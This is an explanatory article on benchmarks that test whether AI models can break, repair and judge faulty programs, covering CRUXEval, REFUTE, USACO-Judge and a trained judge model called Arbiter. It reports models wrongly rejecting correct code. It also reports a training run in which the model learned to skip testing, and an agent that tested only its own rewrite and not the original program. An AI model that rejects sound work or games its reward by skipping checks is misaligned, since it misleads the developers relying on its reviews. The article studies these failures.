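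Being able to solve a problem is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for breaking a covert program. GPT-5 solved only 8.7 percent of the ultrahard problems but broke 28.7 percent of their covert programs. Breaking a program requires finding only one mistake, not writing a fully correct solution. The difference between solved and unsolved problems may also exaggerate how much a solution helps, since Gemini mostly solved easier problems, whose programs are also easier to break and repair.

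Sinha and colleagues tested more directly whether having a solution helps, by giving the models a correct program. This raised o3-mini's success rate at breaking faulty programs only from 8.6 to 9.3 percent. A correct program shows what the output should be, but the model still has to find an input on which the faulty program prints something else.

Models may also remember solutions from their training data. On problems of similar difficulty, Gemini and GPT-OSS-120B solved a smaller share of the recent ones, which suggests that memory helped them with the older ones. Xu and colleagues found no such decline in breaking or repairing, so scores on those tasks probably depend less on memory.

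Breaking and repairing are only loosely connected as well. Gemini tried both tasks on the 216 covert programs with small fixes:

| | Repaired | Not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 62 | 37 |
| Not broken | 42 | 75 |

If breaking and repairing programs were unrelated abilities, Gemini would have done both on about 48 programs. It did both on 62, so success at one makes success at the other somewhat more likely. But it repaired 42 programs (19.44 percent) that it had failed to break.

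Xu and colleagues suspect that the model made some of these corrections by reflex, without working out when the mistake matters. That is plausible, because the model had been told that something was wrong and could change any suspicious line. A simpler explanation is bad luck, since Gemini had only one attempt at breaking each program and broke most covert programs when it had 100. It would probably have broken some of the 42 on a second or third try. Repeating both tasks many times on the same programs would show which explanation accounts for more of the cases.

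Gemini found failing inputs for 37 programs that it did not repair. This is unsurprising, since one failing input does not show how to correct the algorithm. Repair scores also depend on the form of the answer. When Gemini had to write out the whole corrected program instead of a patch, its success rate on the same errors fell from 48.15 to 7.87 percent. A low repair score can therefore mean that a model found the error but could not write the correction in the required form.

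A description of an error can help a model repair a program more than an input that exposes the error. Deng and colleagues had Arbiter review programs that two other models were revising. In some runs, the models received Arbiter's verdict with a written diagnosis, and in others they received it with code that generated a counterexample. Scores were higher with the diagnosis in ten of twelve comparisons, and 3.3 to 6.7 points higher on the hardest problems. Adding the generator to the diagnosis did not consistently improve scores further. The models received the counterexample only as code that produced the input, without the wrong output or the correct one, so this result does not contradict the large benefit that GPT-OSS-120B got from seeing failed tests.

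## What an evaluation of code reasoning should ask for

Breaking and repairing faulty programs are demanding tasks, and many evaluations of how well AI models understand code use easier ones. In some, the model has to predict what a program prints for a given input, while in others it only has to judge whether the program is correct. Both tasks are easy to mark, but a model can do well on them without being able to find a covert error.

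### Predicting a program's output

In CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark, the model must predict exactly what a short Python function returns for a given input. Running the function gives the right answer, so the benchmark needs no specification, checker or reference solution.

The best models now answer about 99 percent of the questions correctly. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested whether models still score this well after small changes to the inputs or the code. They made ten new inputs for each of 684 functions by altering the original input. In a separate test, they rewrote the functions without changing what they do, such as by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or gave the variables unrelated names. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except in the fourth column, which gives the share of functions for which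 the model got all ten new inputs right.

| Model | Original questions | New inputs | All ten new inputs right | Rewritten code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |

GPT-5.2 lost between 20 and 24 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost very little. GPT-5.2's mistakes on the new inputs clustered in certain functions. It got all ten inputs right for 56 percent of the functions, compared with the roughly 10 percent expected if its mistakes had fallen at random.

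Spiess and colleagues see the drop as a sign of brittle understanding, but part of the drop may come from how they ran the test. They used each model's default settings, so the models may have done different amounts of reasoning before answering. When the researchers changed the instructions to mention data types and exceptions, GPT-5.2's score on the original inputs fell to 76 percent, the same as on the new ones. This would be consistent with GPT-5.2 having memorised the published questions in their published wording, though the experiment did not test for this.

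The wording of the instructions mattered even more for inputs that crash the function. GPT-5.2 named the right exception in 15 percent of these cases with the original instructions, which never mention exceptions, and in 81 percent after the researchers added a sentence and an example about exceptions.

Output prediction tests a skill needed to break programs, because a model that can't follow a program on a given input won't detect that the input breaks it. But the task supplies the input, and finding an input that breaks the program is usually the hard part of exposing a covert error. The task also leaves out what the program is supposed to do. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the program that always takes the largest coin prints 3 for an amount of 6. A model that answers "3" gets full marks, whether or not it can identify that two coins would be enough.

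### Judging whether a program is correct

An evaluation that asks whether code is correct requires the model to compare the code with its specification. In an early study of such verdicts, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge whether Java and Python functions were correct. GPT-4-turbo did best, but it accepted half of the incorrect functions.

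Later work has found more of the opposite mistake, rejecting correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) showed five models a correct and a faulty version of each of more than 700 short functions from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a small set of classic algorithms with known bugs). When they asked GPT-4o only for a verdict, it rejected 26.2 percent of the correct HumanEval functions. When they also asked it to explain and fix any fault, it rejected 73.2 percent.

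Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. Nearly half (48.2 percent) were claims of faulty logic, often without an input that would show the fault. Another 14.1 percent relied on requirements that were not in the task.

But some of the models' complaints may have been justified. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and checked the labels. The released tests for MBPP defined their assertions but never called them, so every function that loaded passed. The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 tasks, so one mislabelled function could count against a model several times.

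Farrag first removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests. Counterexamples then exposed errors in 79 more of the programs labeled correct. One was supposed to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not a multiple of 7. The table shows the percentage of supposedly correct programs that the models rejected at each stage.

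| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9 | 60.7 |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Farrag's six models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| Farrag's six models, labels corrected with counterexamples | 3.7 | 5.9 |

The last correction alone removed almost two-thirds of the apparent false rejections. The final figures may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked hardest for errors in programs that the models had rejected. They also exclude 29 programs that fail only at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer that Java can store. If those programs count as correct, the rates are 5.0 and 8.7 percent. A contest problem would state the largest legal input, which would determine whether those programs are correct.

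Even a low rate of false rejection causes many false alarms when most code is correct. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are faulty. At Farrag's corrected rates, a reviewer that must explain and fix errors would reject about ten faulty programs and five correct ones, so a third of its rejections would be wrong. Applying its fixes automatically would do further harm, because 35 of the 121 fixes that the models proposed for programs with no known error failed the tests or did not run.

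A verdict task must include correct programs, or a model can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. UOJ-Bench's set of programs with covert errors has no correct ones. Without tools, the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave the right verdict on 87.6 percent of them but broke 10.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict on 75.7 percent and broke 67.1 percent. Ranking by verdicts alone would put the Qwen model first.

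### Producing a counterexample

A model can't guess a counterexample the way it can guess a verdict. REFUTE, the 2025 benchmark by Sinha and colleagues, requires only counterexamples. They started with 647 Codeforces problems and removed the easiest and those that allow several right answers. For each remaining problem, they chose one program that had given a wrong answer. They preferred programs that someone had hacked after the official tests, then programs that had passed many tests before failing. They also removed 21 programs whose authors had deliberately made them fail on one unlikely number, perhaps as bait for hackers.

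The best model broke fewer than 9 percent of the 324 programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve nearly half of the problems. Sinha and colleagues concluded that finding fault with a solution can be harder for a model than writing one. Xu and colleagues count only 42 of the programs as having covert errors, so the low scores mostly reflect difficulty with overt errors that random tests miss. The scores also come from models of early 2025, and newer models break far more programs even when the errors are covert.

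TestCase-Eval measures two easily confused skills separately. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, collected 100,000 faulty programs for 500 Codeforces problems. In one task, the model receives only the problem and writes tests, which the researchers run on all the faulty programs. In the other, it receives one faulty program and writes a single input to make it fail. Two human experts did both tasks for 20 of the problems.

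| | Faulty programs caught by one test, written without seeing them | Caught by 20 such tests | Faulty programs broken by an input written for that program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the best model | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |

Reading the program helped the experts a lot but does not seem to have helped the model. The comparison is rough, because the last column covers a smaller selection of the programs. But it suggests that a benchmark in which models can submit many general tests mainly measures how well they write test suites, rather than whether they can reason about a particular program. All the programs had failed the official Codeforces tests, so their errors were overt.

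For another benchmark, CodeHackerBench, Shi and colleagues collected about 6,000 programs whose errors the CodeContests+ tests had missed. They count a success if any of a fixed number of attempts makes the program fail. UOJ-Bench's main scores allow only one attempt, so the two benchmarks' success rates are not directly comparable.

### A benchmark with correct and faulty programs

None of these counterexample tasks tests whether a model avoids flagging correct programs as wrong. Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge to test that also. It contains 900 C++ programs, written by five AI models and five human programmers, for the 39 problems in USACO's 2026 contests. A third of the programs were accepted and the rest failed. There are 270 programs for the 18 easier problems and 630 for the 21 harder ones.

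Deng and colleagues also controlled how badly the faulty programs fail. For each of the harder problems, they took four programs from each of five score bands, from 1–19 points up to 80–99. Otherwise, most of the set might have been programs that fail on almost any input. They also removed near-duplicates and favoured programs with different structures and running times. Even a program with 99 points has an overt error, so any program whose errors are all covert must be among the benchmark's 300 accepted programs.

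Arbiter, the model that Deng and colleagues trained for this task, returns a verdict, a written diagnosis and, if it flags a possible error that an input could expose, a short Python program that prints such an input. The models without tools return only the verdict and the input program. Verdict accuracy is the share of programs that a model correctly accepts or rejects. Hack success is the share of faulty programs that the model's input breaks, and accepting a faulty program counts as a failure. The table gives percentages for the harder problems.

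| Model | Verdict accuracy | Accepted programs it also accepted | Hack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.8 | 80.5 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.4 | 67.6 | 87.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.9 | 50.3 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 64.6 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with tools | 65.3 | 61.4 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with tools | 77.6 | 86.2 | 65.3 |
| Arbiter, with tools | 84.5 | 67.3 | 79.4 |

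A model that rejected every program would have a verdict accuracy of 66.7 percent. GPT-OSS-120B does barely better, and the Qwen model does slightly worse. The Qwen model's accuracy is almost the same with and without tools, although its behaviour is very different. It rejects three-quarters of the accepted programs without tools, but with tools it accepts most of them and breaks more than twice as many of the faulty ones.

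Hack success can be just as misleading by itself, since it doesn't penalize a model for attacking correct programs. In one of Deng and colleagues' training runs, hack success stayed at about 60 percent while verdict accuracy fell from 74.8 to 57.8 percent. The model had begun attacking more of the faulty programs, but its answers were also getting longer and more of them ran out of time, so the two effects on hack success nearly cancelled out.

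### Training a model to find evidence

Deng and colleagues trained Arbiter from the Qwen model on 20,000 programs for 6,145 other problems. Nearly half of the faulty programs had scored at least 76 points, so many of their errors were hard to find. In an earlier trial run that rewarded only correct verdicts, the model learned to skip testing more often, and the share of attempts that used no tools rose from 45 percent to more than 70 percent by the end of the run.

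The final scheme gives most of its reward for inputs that break the program, but it also gives 0.05 points if the model's input program runs and 0.10 if the input is legal. These small rewards let the model start learning before it first breaks a program. Naming the right type of failure adds 0.05, and breaking a program that the official tests had accepted adds a bonus of 0.10.

Training raised Arbiter's hack success from 40.6 to 62.7 percent across USACO-Judge and UOJ-Bench, and its verdict accuracy on USACO-Judge from 71.4 to 87.4 percent. On the harder USACO problems, most of the improvement was on faulty programs. Arbiter attacked 92 percent of them, up from 70 percent before training, and a larger share of its legal inputs made them fail. It was only slightly better at recognising correct programs, and still rejected about a third of those that had passed the official tests.

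Deng and colleagues also tried penalizing the model for accepting a faulty program. On the harder problems, the published percentages imply that the penalty cut wrong acceptances from 46 to 31 but also cut correct ones from 161 to 132, so the model rejected 29 more correct programs. They left the penalty out of the final version, but it might be a reasonable choice for a judge that must keep errors out of aircraft software.

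Arbiter's verdicts help in choosing among programs. On LiveCodeBench, a program picked at random from 64 attempts by one Qwen model was right 66.2 percent of the time. Picking one that Arbiter had accepted raised this to 82.6 percent, and a perfect choice would have reached 86.3 percent.

In another experiment, GPT-OSS-120B revised its solutions to the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. Its expected score was 385 points with Arbiter's feedback and 335 with the official judge's, and a gold medal required 361. The model could make 50 submissions per problem in both conditions, but the setup favoured Arbiter in other ways. With the judge's feedback, the model started ten attempts per problem and used a submission each time it got feedback. With Arbiter's feedback, it started 50 attempts for each program or subtask it worked on, and the reviews used no submissions.

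### Whether the diagnoses were right

A model may find an input that breaks a program without identifying the error, for instance by simply trying a very large input. To see how often Arbiter identified the error correctly, three competitive programmers read 400 of its diagnoses of programs written by GPT-OSS-120B. They judged 332 correct, 65 incorrect and three too vague to be useful.

The programmers worked independently and agreed on all 400, which is less surprising given that they could see each program's official score and the first test it had failed. A rule also decided some of the hardest cases. Arbiter's claim of an error in an accepted program counted as correct only if a validated input exposed the error.

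The overall rate of 83 percent overstates how well Arbiter explains errors, because 169 of its 400 diagnoses were correct findings that nothing was wrong. Of the other 231 diagnoses, 163 (71 percent) were correct. Among those 163, 134 identified specific code, and 88 of the 134 also described how to fix it. Twelve of the 163 described only a symptom. In one of these twelve, Arbiter reported that a program gave each of two equally likely positions a probability of 3/4, but could only guess at the cause.

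Arbiter's counterexamples worked for 71.6 percent of the correct diagnoses that came with one and for 10.3 percent of the incorrect or vague ones. Hack success is therefore a reasonable substitute for reading diagnoses by hand, though it misses more than a quarter of the correct diagnoses that came with a counterexample, because the counterexample did not work.

### Labels that a counterexample can overturn

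Every verdict task needs labels, and official tests are the obvious source. In USACO-Judge, however, a noticeable share of those labels were wrong. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each broke 16 of the 210 accepted programs for the harder problems, or 7.6 percent. (Deng and colleagues chose programs for variety, so the rate among all USACO submissions may be different.)

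Deng and colleagues count such programs as faulty when they calculate hack success, but their figures for verdict accuracy seem to use the official labels. By those labels, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 41 of the 210 programs, or 20 percent. Excluding the 16 that it broke, it rejected 25 of 194, or 13 percent, and some of those 25 may also be faulty. On the easier problems, it rejected three accepted programs and broke two of them. As in Farrag's study, some rejections that look too strict are correct, because the model found errors that the tests missed.

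Correcting labels during an evaluation can treat models unequally. On the harder problems, the hack scores imply 436 faulty programs for GPT-5.5 but 429 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with tools, so a program was apparently relabelled as faulty only for the models that broke it. A model that accepted the same program was not penalised. The organisers could avoid this by pooling the validated counterexamples from all the models and rescoring every model. The labels would still be more reliable for programs that many models had tried to break than for programs that all of them had accepted.

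### Telling the model that the code is faulty

UOJ-Bench presents every program to the model as faulty, so the score mainly reflects how well the model can find an input that breaks the program. In USACO-Judge, the model must decide whether each program is faulty, so the score also depends on whether it flags a possible error in the first place, which is closer to reviewing new code.

Telling the model that a program contains an error made little difference to GPT-OSS-120B, but it probably matters more for Claude Opus 4.8, whose main difficulty with covert errors was noticing them. Withholding this information is useful only if the evaluation set also contains correct programs.

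A model that believes the code is faulty may also change code that was correct. Farrag cites a study in which AI agents damaged correct work after being told it was wrong. A high score on a set where every program is known to be faulty is therefore weak evidence that a model would review code well.

### Letting the model run code

An evaluation without tools measures how much a model can work out by reading, while one with tools is a better guide to what it would find in practice. The results can differ greatly. On every part of the two benchmarks, one attempt by Arbiter broke more programs than eight attempts by the original Qwen model without tools, although Arbiter's extra training accounts for some of that difference.

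Permission to run code does not guarantee that a model will test the program in front of it. Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 HumanEval functions and allowed it to run Python. It rejected all 157 faulty functions, but also 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18 percent. The six models without tools had rejected an average of 9 percent. (These figures use the labels from before the search for counterexamples, so some of the 26 may have been faulty.)

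The agent ran commands in 171 of its reviews. In 168 of those, it first replaced the function with its own corrected version and ran only that. Such a run can show that the correction works, but not that the original was wrong. When the task requires a counterexample, the judge runs the original program on it, so a model that tested only its own rewrite gets credit only if its input makes the original fail.
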